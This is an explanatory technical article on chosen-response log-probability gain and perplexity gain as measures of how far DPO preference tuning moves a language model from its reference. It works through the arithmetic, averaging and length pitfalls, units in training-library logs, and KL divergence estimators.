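# Perplexity gain and preference log-probability gain as measures of how far preference tuning has moved a language model

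## What does it mean for a preference-tuned model to move from its reference?

In preference tuning, a developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and adjusts a language model towards the better kind. This normally happens after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Before preference tuning begins, the developer freezes a copy of the model, called the reference model. The model that continues to change is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy has "moved" if it now gives different probabilities to the same text than the reference model does.

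### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01.

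For a response of several hundred tokens the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. Logarithms solve this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of preference tuning for speech models, writes the sum in the standard way:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

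Here x is the prompt, y the response, y_j its j-th token and y_{<j} the tokens before it. In the small example the sum is about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer they are to zero, the more probable the response. If two models' log-probabilities for a response differ by 1, one model gives it about 2.7 times the probability the other does.

Perplexity is calculated by averaging the same log-probabilities over the tokens instead of summing them, reversing the sign and applying the exponential function. *OPT-Engine* (2026) uses this formula to measure how hard a problem statement is to predict. The three-token response has a perplexity of about 4.6, equivalent to choosing among 4.6 equally probable tokens at each step.

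### From imitation to comparison

Supervised fine-tuning optimises these log-probabilities directly. Its loss, as given in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), is the negative average log-probability of the demonstration responses, so training makes each demonstration more probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the curated answer used in supervised fine-tuning with the ranking of candidate behaviours used in preference tuning. A ranking does not specify a probability for either response, and this causes many of the difficulties in interpreting the two gains.

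*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. The response they pick is called chosen and the other rejected. The fine-tuned model then serves as the reference. Developers who reuse a public dataset may not have the model that wrote it, and for them the paper's substitute is a model first trained on the chosen responses. Practice has since moved further from this procedure. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that most popular preference datasets now use a strong model's judgments instead of a person's. He also notes that for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models of 2025, the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Neither response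 in such data necessarily resembles what the reference model would have written.

### The objective and the loss

The older way of using preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. The developer trains a separate reward model to give chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones, and then trains the policy to produce responses with high scores. The second step maximises

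$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward r of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, weighted by the positive number β. This divergence is the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's, taken over text that the policy produces. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference can get high scores that don't reflect better responses. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

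Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, reaches the same objective without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the best policy under the objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. Each response's probability grows or shrinks according to its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

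$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So the reward of a response equals β times the change in its log-probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The next step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from four log-probabilities, with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one:

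$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Training averages this loss over all pairs. The first log-ratio is the chosen gain, which is how much the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response above the reference model's value. The second is the rejected gain. Their difference is the margin gain. The function σ turns the scaled margin gain into the modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen response, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every gain is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

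The loss depends on the two gains only through their difference. Suppose β = 0.1 and one policy has raised the chosen response by 2 log units and lowered the rejected response by 3, while another has lowered the chosen response by 10 and the rejected response by 15. Both have a margin gain of 5 and so the same loss, about 0.47, though the second policy has become far less likely to write the response that the judge preferred. Lambert warns of this in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on training with human feedback, and reports that in a DPO run on a small Olmo model the log-probability of chosen responses could fall while the margin widened. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured a chosen gain of −11.90 and a rejected gain of −26.35 on Pythia-410M, a small open model, with a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The resulting margin gain of 14.45 still looks healthy.

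### What β does to the distance

A larger β pushes the policy away from its reference more strongly at the start of training, but the push fades after a shorter move. This explains why two common descriptions of β are both right. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as controlling deviation from the reference, with a larger β keeping the policy closer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, describes it as controlling "the strength of the preference signal". The size of the push that a pair gives to the policy is proportional to β·σ(−β × margin gain). At the start, the margin gain is zero and this is β/2, so the push grows with β. The push then fades as β times the margin gain grows. For the modelled preference to reach 95 per cent, the margin gain has to be about 29 log units at β = 0.1 but only about 6 at β = 0.5.

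Lambert calls the resulting distance "static", meaning that β and the dataset determine the solution DPO moves towards, which is true of the idealised problem. In a real dataset, however, each pair usually has a single verdict, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin gain rises, and no finite margin gain brings it to zero. The distance therefore also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and it can differ considerably between runs with the same β.

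Experiments roughly support the trade-off. *Antislop* (2025) used DPO to train gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, not to produce any of 1,000 overused expressions. At β = 1.0 the quality of the model's writing fell by less than 1 per cent, but training suppressed only 74.7 per cent of the banned items. At lower settings, down to 0.01, quality fell markedly. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) varied β for a Mistral model that writes nursing notes on heart failure, and measured perplexity. Perplexity was 0.99 lower than the supervised model's at β = 0.01 and 1.21 lower at β = 0.05. The paper takes this as a sign that moderate values are best, but each figure has a spread of nearly 3 points, so a gap of 0.2 is weak evidence for ranking the settings. The fall in perplexity is more interesting, because it means a policy can move away from its reference and become better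 at predicting the test text.

### Two measurements from fixed text

Perplexity gain is the policy's perplexity on a fixed text minus the reference model's on the same text, so it rises as the text becomes less probable under the policy. Preference log-probability gain, or chosen gain, is the policy's log-probability of a chosen response minus the reference model's, so it rises as the response becomes more probable.

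Developers want these numbers because they are easy to compute. They require only the token probabilities from a single forward pass of each model over existing text. To judge the policy's actual answers, a developer has to generate them and then pay people or run another model to compare them. Even estimating KL divergence requires fresh samples from the policy. DPO computes the log-probabilities of both responses anyway, and Lambert points out that developers can compute the reference model's values once, before training, and store them.

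Both names are descriptive, and no paper seems to have introduced them as a pair. The quantities appear under many labels. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* has a "Δ vs SFT" column for the change in perplexity, and Mouiche and Bahi write "Δ Chosen" for the chosen gain. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* multiplies the log-ratio by β and calls the result a "reference-relative score". Hugging Face's library logs the same product as "rewards/chosen", so a logged value of −1 at β = 0.1 means a chosen gain of −10.

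The closest published comparison of the two measures is a table in *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026). It reports the change in perplexity on 63 desirable responses alongside a win rate based on comparing log-probabilities with those of the base model on 129 prompts. DPO and DMAPO, the paper's own method, raised perplexity by almost the same amount (0.67 and 0.68), but their win rates were 43.4 and 90.7 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 1.54 and had the lowest win rate, 32.6 per cent. The paper acknowledges that the labels behind the win rate came from the same family of evaluators that had selected the training data, so the ranking of methods deserves little weight. But the two columns show no consistent relation, which is harder to dismiss and suggests that the two kinds of measurement are not interchangeable.

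### Distance, direction and duration

A developer looking at these numbers may want to know how far the model has moved, whether it has moved in a good direction, or whether training has gone on too long. It is easy to mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another.

The policy's distance from the reference model is how much their probabilities differ, whether or not the change is an improvement. The gains measure this difference only on a fixed set of responses, which covers a small part of what a model can write. Together AI's *preference fine tuning*, the manual of a commercial training service, lists KL divergence and the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses as separate metrics, and recommends the log-probabilities for finding out why a run has stalled.

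Judging whether a model has moved in a good direction requires a standard of what is better, and preference labels supply only a relative one. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the accuracy implicit in DPO measures how often the policy has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. A policy can do that on every pair and still rank many of them wrongly, because the reference may have strongly favoured the rejected response. For example, if the reference favours the rejected response by 20 log units, a margin gain of 5 leaves the policy favouring it by 15. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often references favour the rejected response, using models built from Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset. Even a reference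 that had already been through preference tuning gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45 per cent of pairs. The comparison did not correct for length, and longer responses have lower total log-probabilities, so some of those cases may reflect length more than the model's preference. The labels also don't show where lost probability has gone. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that it can move from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning.

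Judging whether training has gone on too long requires comparing checkpoints, the saved versions of the policy, on some measure of quality outside the loss. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. One of them overfitted so badly that its score on the banking tasks fell to 0.01. Whether the chosen gain was positive was a better guide for choosing a checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy. This finding comes from one benchmark and a modest number of runs, but it is a reason to record the chosen gain separately, since its sign can't be determined from the DPO loss.

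## How are the two gains calculated?

Both gains start from the same data: the log-probabilities that the reference model and the policy give to an existing response y of T tokens, given a prompt x. The chosen gain G_c, the rejected gain G_r and the margin gain M are differences between totals for whole responses:

$$G_c = \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)$$

$$G_r = \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)$$

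$$M = G_c - G_r$$

Perplexity gain uses the average per token instead of the total, and takes an exponential before subtracting:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\pi}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{PPL} = \mathrm{PPL}_{\pi} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

The signs run in opposite directions: when a chosen response becomes less probable, its chosen gain is negative and its perplexity gain is positive.

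### One measurement in two units

On a single response the two gains always agree. Dividing one model's perplexity by the other's gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\pi}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{T}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{G_c}{T}\right)$$

The tuned model's perplexity divided by the reference model's is the exponential of minus the chosen gain per token. Anyone who knows the response's length and its perplexity under the reference model can calculate either gain from the other. A negative chosen gain on a response always comes with a positive perplexity gain, so finding both gives a developer no more evidence than finding one.

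Here is the calculation for a chosen response of four tokens:

| Token | Reference model | Policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total | −4.0 | −5.2 | −1.2 |
| Average | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 3.67 | +0.95 |

The chosen gain is −1.2, or −0.3 per token. The perplexity gain is +0.95, and the perplexity ratio is 1.35, the exponential of 0.3. If the log-probability of the rejected response falls from −6 to −9 during the same training, the rejected gain is −3 and the margin gain is +1.8.

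A perplexity gain also depends on how predictable the text was initially. A fall of 0.3 in log-probability per token adds 0.95 to a perplexity of 2.72 but about 7 to a perplexity of 20. The ratio of perplexities (or its logarithm) is more useful than the difference for comparing changes on different texts.

### Averaging over many responses

Published figures normally average over a whole dataset, and dividing each response's gain by its length before averaging can change the sign of the result. Suppose a ten-token response has a chosen gain of +5 and a hundred-token response has a chosen gain of −10. The average chosen gain is −2.5. Per token, the short response gained 0.5 and the long one lost 0.1, so the average per-token gain is +0.2. Averaging totals gives long responses more influence, while averaging per-token gains gives each response the same influence. Both choices are valid, but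 a report of "average log-probability gain" is ambiguous unless it specifies which one it uses.

Perplexity involves a similar choice. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* sums the negative log-probabilities of all tokens in the dataset, divides by the number of tokens, and then takes the exponential. With this method the identity holds for the whole dataset, because the ratio of perplexities equals exp(−average chosen gain / average length). In the example above, perplexity rises by about 5 per cent, consistent with the chosen gain of −2.5.

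Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, instead define perplexity as the average of the perplexities of individual responses, so the exponential comes before the averaging. This gives far more weight to the least predictable responses. Suppose two responses of equal length have average negative log-probabilities of 1.0 and 3.0 under the reference model, and 1.4 and 2.8 under the policy. Perplexity rises from 7.39 to 8.17 (a gain of +0.78) if the exponential comes last, but falls from 11.40 to 10.25 (a gain of −1.15) if it comes first.

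### Length

Long responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, and this can dominate a comparison. Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from each of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities the model gave them. In most pairs, one response had nearly all of the combined probability. They suspect this is due to differences in length, since a response's probability generally decays exponentially as it gets longer.

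Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes much of this effect, because both models score the same tokens, but small per-token changes still add up. If every token of every response becomes less probable by 0.01 log units, a chosen response of 500 tokens has a gain of −5 and a rejected response of 100 tokens has a gain of −1. The margin gain is then −4, even though the change per token is the same in both responses. Dividing each gain by its response's length would make the margin gain zero.

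Developers call this division length normalisation, and it is also available within the training loss. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, the manual of another training library, describes a switch for averaging log-probabilities over tokens in the preference term. Hugging Face has a loss option, "sigmoid_norm", that divides by the number of tokens, and a separate setting that reduces the weight of tokens beyond the length that the two responses share. PyTorch includes SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability of a response as its reward. These options change both the training and the scale of the numbers. In the four-token example, the chosen gain is −1.2 as a total and −0.3 as an average, and for a response of 500 tokens the total would be 500 times the average. A β suited to totals is therefore usually too small for averages,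 and logged rewards from the two kinds of run may not be comparable.

Even after averaging, one very improbable token can outweigh all the others. A log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so one token can lose more than the rest could gain. Suppose the reference model gives each of 100 tokens a log-probability of −0.5, for a total of −50. The policy raises 99 of them to −0.45 but lowers the remaining one to −12, which is a probability of about 6 in a million. The total is now −56.55, so the chosen gain is −6.55 and perplexity rises from 1.65 to 1.76. The effect on perplexity is much larger in a short response. If the third token in the table had fallen to −12 instead of −2.8, the policy's perplexity would have been 36.6 instead of 3.67.

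Such a token may matter a lot, for example if it is the word "not" or the final digit of an answer, or it may just be an odd spelling that the policy has learned to avoid. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the gains alone, and so should look at the differences token by token before interpreting a large change.

### Which tokens count

Preference tuning normally scores only the response. Together AI, for example, computes its loss from the preferred and non-preferred outputs and ignores the setting that would include the input. For perplexity, Hugging Face labels context tokens −100, so the model can still use them but they are excluded from the average. If the prompt is included by mistake, its log-ratio is added equally to the chosen and rejected gains, so it cancels in the margin gain but not in the chosen gain. Including the prompt can also dilute a change in perplexity. For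 example, adding a prompt of 16 tokens, each with a log-probability of −1.0 under both models, would leave the chosen gain in the table at −1.2 but cut the perplexity gain from 0.95 to 0.17.

The amount of context matters too. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so a developer has to cut a long text into windows, and the tokens at the start of each window have little or nothing before them. Hugging Face measured GPT-2 Large, an older open model, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity was 19.44 with separate windows of 1,024 tokens and 16.44 with windows that overlapped by half. This difference of 3 points is larger than the effects of preference tuning that *Less Data, Better Alignment* reported. Both models therefore have to score the text under the same procedure, and subtracting a perplexity published elsewhere from one's own measurement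 is risky.

The end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the response, is easy to overlook. Leaving it out gives the probability of any response that begins with this text, rather than the probability of this exact response. A policy that has learned to write longer responses may give the token a much lower probability after a short answer. If its log-probability fell from −0.1 to −3.0 in the four-token example, including it would change the chosen gain from −1.2 to −4.1.

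Truncation can remove the token without anyone noticing. By default, Hugging Face's DPO trainer limits a sequence to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start, so a long response loses its ending. An average over the dataset then mixes complete and truncated responses. This is a particular problem for mathematics, where a chosen and a rejected solution may differ mainly in their last lines.

A chat template, the fixed pattern of markers that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, adds further tokens. Hugging Face's trainer applies the model's template automatically to conversational data, whereas in Thinking Machines' commercial training service, the user selects a format by name, according to its *DPO guide*. If the template is missing or wrong, a model may assign a response a low probability only because the format is unfamiliar. If the reference model was not trained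 on the template, part of any positive gain may come from the policy's adjustment to the format, and that part will tend to appear in both the chosen and rejected gains.

Scoring the responses before the first training step catches many of these mistakes, because every gain should be zero at that point. If any isn't, the two calculations differ somewhere. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so gives two identical models different outputs. Hugging Face's trainer disables dropout in both models by default.

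### Which text to score

The chosen gain requires a response that a person or an automated judge has preferred, but perplexity gain can be measured on any text. The meaning of perplexity gain therefore depends on the source of the text.

When computed on the chosen responses used for training, both gains measure how training has changed the probability of text the policy has already seen. Testing whether the change extends to new prompts requires pairs held out of training. Many logs contain only the training figures. Hugging Face's trainer runs no evaluation unless the user requests it, and by default it goes through the dataset three times, so in the later passes it measures pairs that have already influenced the policy. Successive log entries also come from different batches. Scoring a fixed set of held-out pairs at each checkpoint avoids both problems.

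Neutral text is text that nobody has labelled as chosen or rejected, such as encyclopedia articles. A rise in perplexity on this text suggests that preference tuning has changed the model's predictions well outside the preference data. A model tuned to answer questions may reasonably become worse at predicting the next line of an encyclopedia, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean the model has been damaged.

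Text sampled from one of the two models has a bias built into it. No model can predict a source better, on average, than the source's own probabilities do. Text written by the reference model will therefore look less probable under any policy that differs from it, whether the policy is better or worse. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. On the reference model's answers, the policy's perplexity is 2.5 and the reference model's is 2, a perplexity gain of +0.5. On the policy's answers, the policy's perplexity is about 1.65 and the reference model's is still 2, a gain of −0.35. The same two models thus produce gains of opposite sign. (The underlying average log-ratios, up to sign, are the two directions of the KL divergence.)

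This also affects preference data, because chosen responses often come from a particular model. If the reference model wrote them, they start out relatively probable, so their probability can fall further. If a much stronger model wrote them, the policy may raise their probability just by learning that model's style.

Some studies measure each model's perplexity on text it generated itself. This mainly reflects entropy, the average negative log-probability of a model's own output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses and low when it concentrates on a few. For example, a model that chooses evenly among 16 one-token answers has a perplexity of 16 on its own samples. If training narrows this to two equally likely answers, the perplexity falls to 2, and if the model always gives the same answer, it falls to 1, regardless of how good the answers are. The change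 is not a perplexity gain as defined here, because the reference model and the policy are scored on different texts.

Xiao and colleagues report perplexity on the model's own samples and treat lower values as better. Their results show how much the averaging matters. On Llama-2-7B, they compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with their own method, which aims to preserve minority preferences. In one setting, RLHF gave a perplexity of 4.82 and an entropy of 1.05, while their method gave 10.73 and 0.56. These two measurements seem to conflict, because an entropy of 0.56 per token would correspond to a perplexity of about 1.75 if every response were equally predictable.

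Averaging after taking the exponential may explain it. If 99 per cent of responses had an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the other 1 per cent had −6.8, the entropy would be 0.56 and the average perplexity would be 10.6, almost exactly the published values. A few garbled responses could have produced a high perplexity even though the model's output had otherwise become narrower. The published averages aren't enough to confirm this, but they show that own-sample perplexity may rise or fall as a model's output narrows, depending on a few extreme responses.

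### What training tools log

With most tools, the user has to do the last step of the arithmetic. Hugging Face's trainer, for example, logs the gains multiplied by β. For the four-token example at β = 0.1, it would show −0.12 under "rewards/chosen", −0.30 under "rewards/rejected" and 0.18 under "rewards/margins". The trainer also logs the policy's own log-probabilities as "logps/chosen" and "logps/rejected", and the entropy of its token predictions on the scored text. This entropy isn't computed on responses sampled from the policy, so it is not the quantity that Xiao and colleagues measured.

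"logps/chosen" appears to be the total log-probability of a chosen response, averaged over the dataset, although Hugging Face describes it as an average over the response's tokens. In one DPO run on AlphaNeural, a site that hosts models, the value was −1,201.9 at step 10 and −1,176.9 at step 40. No usable model gives the average token a log-probability of −1,200, so these values must be totals. Over the same steps, "rewards/chosen" rose from 0.81 to 3.31. This rise of 2.50 is a tenth of the rise in log-probability, which implies that β was 0.1. The chosen gain at step 40 was therefore 33.1, and the reference model's log-probability for the chosen responses was about −1,210. Converting the gain into a ratio of perplexities would also require the average response length, which the log's metrics don't include.

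A sample log from Thinking Machines shows why units need checking. After 50 steps at what appears to be β = 0.1, the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322. Their difference is 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth of that. The logged loss of 0.6838 is compatible with a margin of 0.0215 but not with 0.0021, because an average scaled margin of 0.0021 would mean an average loss of at least 0.692. The rewards therefore seem to include β already, and the logged margin seems to include it twice. If so, dividing the rewards and their difference by β gives a chosen gain of about 0.54 and a margin gain of about 0.21, whereas dividing the logged margin by β once would give 0.02. The log also gives an average negative log-probability of 1.87 on test data, which corresponds to a perplexity of 6.5.

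Twinkle's *DPOMetric* records the reference model's log-probabilities next to the policy's, so the user can subtract one from the other without knowing β. If a tool gives only the policy's values, the user can measure them on the same pairs before the first training step and use the results as the reference values. The AlignTune toolkit by Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) lists perplexity among its general metrics and the log-ratio among its DPO-specific ones. A user could easily report the two as independent checks without realising that they contain the same information on chosen responses.

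The reference model must also stay fixed for logged gains to measure the total change from the starting model. Hugging Face's trainer has an option, off by default, that mixes the policy into the reference model every 512 steps, with a weight of 0.6 on the policy. After each update, the logged rewards measure the change from a more recent model, so they can shrink even if the policy has not moved back towards its starting point. To measure the total change in such a run, the developer has to keep the original model and score the responses with it separately.

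## Do the gains measure distance from the reference?

The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is its KL divergence from the reference model. The log-ratios behind the gains average to a KL divergence only if one of the two models generated the scored text, which is not the case for most preference data. On text from any other source, a gain shows whether the policy is closer to that source than the reference model is, and a policy can change a great deal without getting closer to the source or farther from it.

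### KL divergence in both directions

For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible response, and each response contributes its log-ratio multiplied by the probability that the policy writes it. Swapping the two models gives KL(reference, policy), where the multipliers are the reference model's probabilities. Both quantities are zero if the models are identical and positive otherwise.

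Lambert explains KL divergence as the extra length that results from encoding a source with a code built for a different source, rather than with its own code, which is the shortest. The extra length usually changes if the two sources are swapped, so KL is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, although practitioners often call it one. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes KL as the distance that optimisation has "spent".

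KL(policy, reference) grows when the policy often writes things to which the reference model gave low probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback penalises this direction. KL(reference, policy) grows when the policy stops writing things that the reference model often wrote. Suppose a policy never produces a response that had a probability of 0.1 under the reference model, and raises the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. KL(policy, reference) is then only about 0.11, but KL(reference, policy) is infinite.

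### What an average log-ratio measures

Suppose a developer scores text from some source s, which could be a person, a stronger model or one of the two models being compared. The average log-ratio on that text is a difference between two divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, \pi)$$

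Each divergence on the right contains the average log-probability that s assigns to its own text. Subtracting one divergence from the other cancels this term and leaves the log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. If s is the source of the chosen responses, the left side is the average chosen gain. The perplexity ratio on the same text follows the same rule, with the sign reversed.

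If the policy generated the text, KL(s, policy) is zero and the average log-ratio equals KL(policy, reference). If the reference model generated it, the average log-ratio equals −KL(reference, policy), so the average drop in log-probability equals KL(reference, policy).

If the chosen responses come from a third source, such as human writers, neither term disappears. Suppose the reference model's divergence from those responses is 40 log units per response. If training lowers the policy's divergence to 35, the average chosen gain is +5. If the policy changes completely but its divergence stays at 40, the average chosen gain is zero. If its divergence rises to 45, the gain is −5, and the policy may have moved more or less than in the other two cases.

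Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO comes close to making the chosen gain a true measure of distance. If the reference model reproduced the distribution of those responses exactly, the average chosen gain would be −KL(reference, policy). *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) uses this argument to show that the logged reward of chosen responses should fall after such fine-tuning. In its runs without the fine-tuning, the average reward had little discernible trend and the reward of chosen responses stayed above zero. A real reference model fits the chosen responses only approximately, so even with the fine-tuning, the chosen gain is a rough estimate of the divergence.

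### Four responses and three policies

A small example shows how badly the chosen gain can rank policies by distance. Suppose a model can give only four responses to a prompt: the chosen response, the rejected response, and two others, C and D, which don't appear in any preference pair. The table shows the reference model and three possible results of training.

| | Chosen | Rejected | C | D | Chosen gain | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) |
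|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 | +0.69 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Policy 2 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.4775 | 0.4775 | −1.61 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Policy 3 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.36 |

The reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses equal probability, while each of the three policies makes the chosen response eight times as probable as the rejected one. The margin gain is therefore ln 8, about 2.08, for each policy, and the DPO loss is also the same (0.59 at β = 0.1).

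Policy 1 fits the usual description of preference tuning, since the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less so. Policy 2 moves probability from both responses to C and D. Policy 3 leaves the chosen response's probability unchanged but moves almost all of D's probability to C. Its chosen gain of zero would suggest that it hadn't moved, but it is the furthest of the three from the reference model in both directions.

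The perplexity of the chosen response can't correct this mistake, because it contains the same information. Measuring perplexity on other text helps only if that text includes what has changed. Suppose each response is a single token, and the developer scores a text in which C and D are equally frequent. Its perplexity is 3.33 under the reference model, 3.64 under policy 1, 2.09 under policy 2 and 16.1 under policy 3. These scores show that policy 3 has almost stopped producing D, but they also make policy 2 look like an improvement on the reference model. If the text contained only C, policy 3 would have the lowest perplexity, 1.30.

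In a real model, C and D stand for nearly everything that it could write.

### Estimating KL from samples

One can compute KL exactly over four possible responses, but a language model can write infinitely many, so developers estimate KL(policy, reference) by sampling responses from the policy, scoring them with both models and averaging the log-ratios. According to RLHF Book, practitioners monitor this estimate during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

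The estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many repetitions. It is also noisy, because individual log-ratios can be negative even though KL can't. Under policy 1, the log-ratio is +0.69 for the chosen response, −0.09 for C or D, and −1.39 for the rejected response. An estimate from a single sample would be negative 60 per cent of the time.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared this simple estimator with two alternatives. Let r be the reference model's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's. The three estimators average the following quantities over the samples:

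$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r$$

The simple estimator is k1. The squared logarithm in k2 can't be negative, which reduces the noise, but k2 is biased. The third estimator, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. This doesn't change the average, because r averages 1 over the policy's samples as long as the policy gives nonzero probability to every response the reference can produce. It also keeps every value from being negative, since r − 1 is never smaller than log r.

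Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves of equal width. When the curves were very close (a true KL of 0.005), the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for both k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would therefore take about 40,000 samples with k1 but about 200 with k3. When the curves were further apart (a true KL of 0.5), k3 lost most of its advantage over k1. Its standard deviation was 1.7 times the true value, compared with 2 times for k1. The bias of k2 rose from 0.2 per cent to 25 per cent.

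With language models, k3 can be much worse than k1, as the four-response example shows. For policy 1, k3 lowers the standard deviation of a single sample from 0.52 to 0.35, but for policy 3, k3 raises it from 0.67 to 3.9. The increase comes from response D, which policy 3 produces only once in 200 samples but which is 60 times as probable under the reference model. When D appears, its k3 value is 54.9, while the true average is 0.65.

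Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in a real model. They used DPO to make a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews write more positive reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. The simple estimator gave a KL of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when it used one sample per prompt. Schulman's k3 gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its large errors came from rare samples, often negative reviews that had a high probability under the original model. In theory k3 is unbiased, and Amini and colleagues attribute its bias here to numerical instability.

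The simple estimator uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy sampled. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in the sampled response, and add up the results. Like the simple estimate, theirs is unbiased, but it can't be negative and never has a higher variance. In the film-review test, it lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten.

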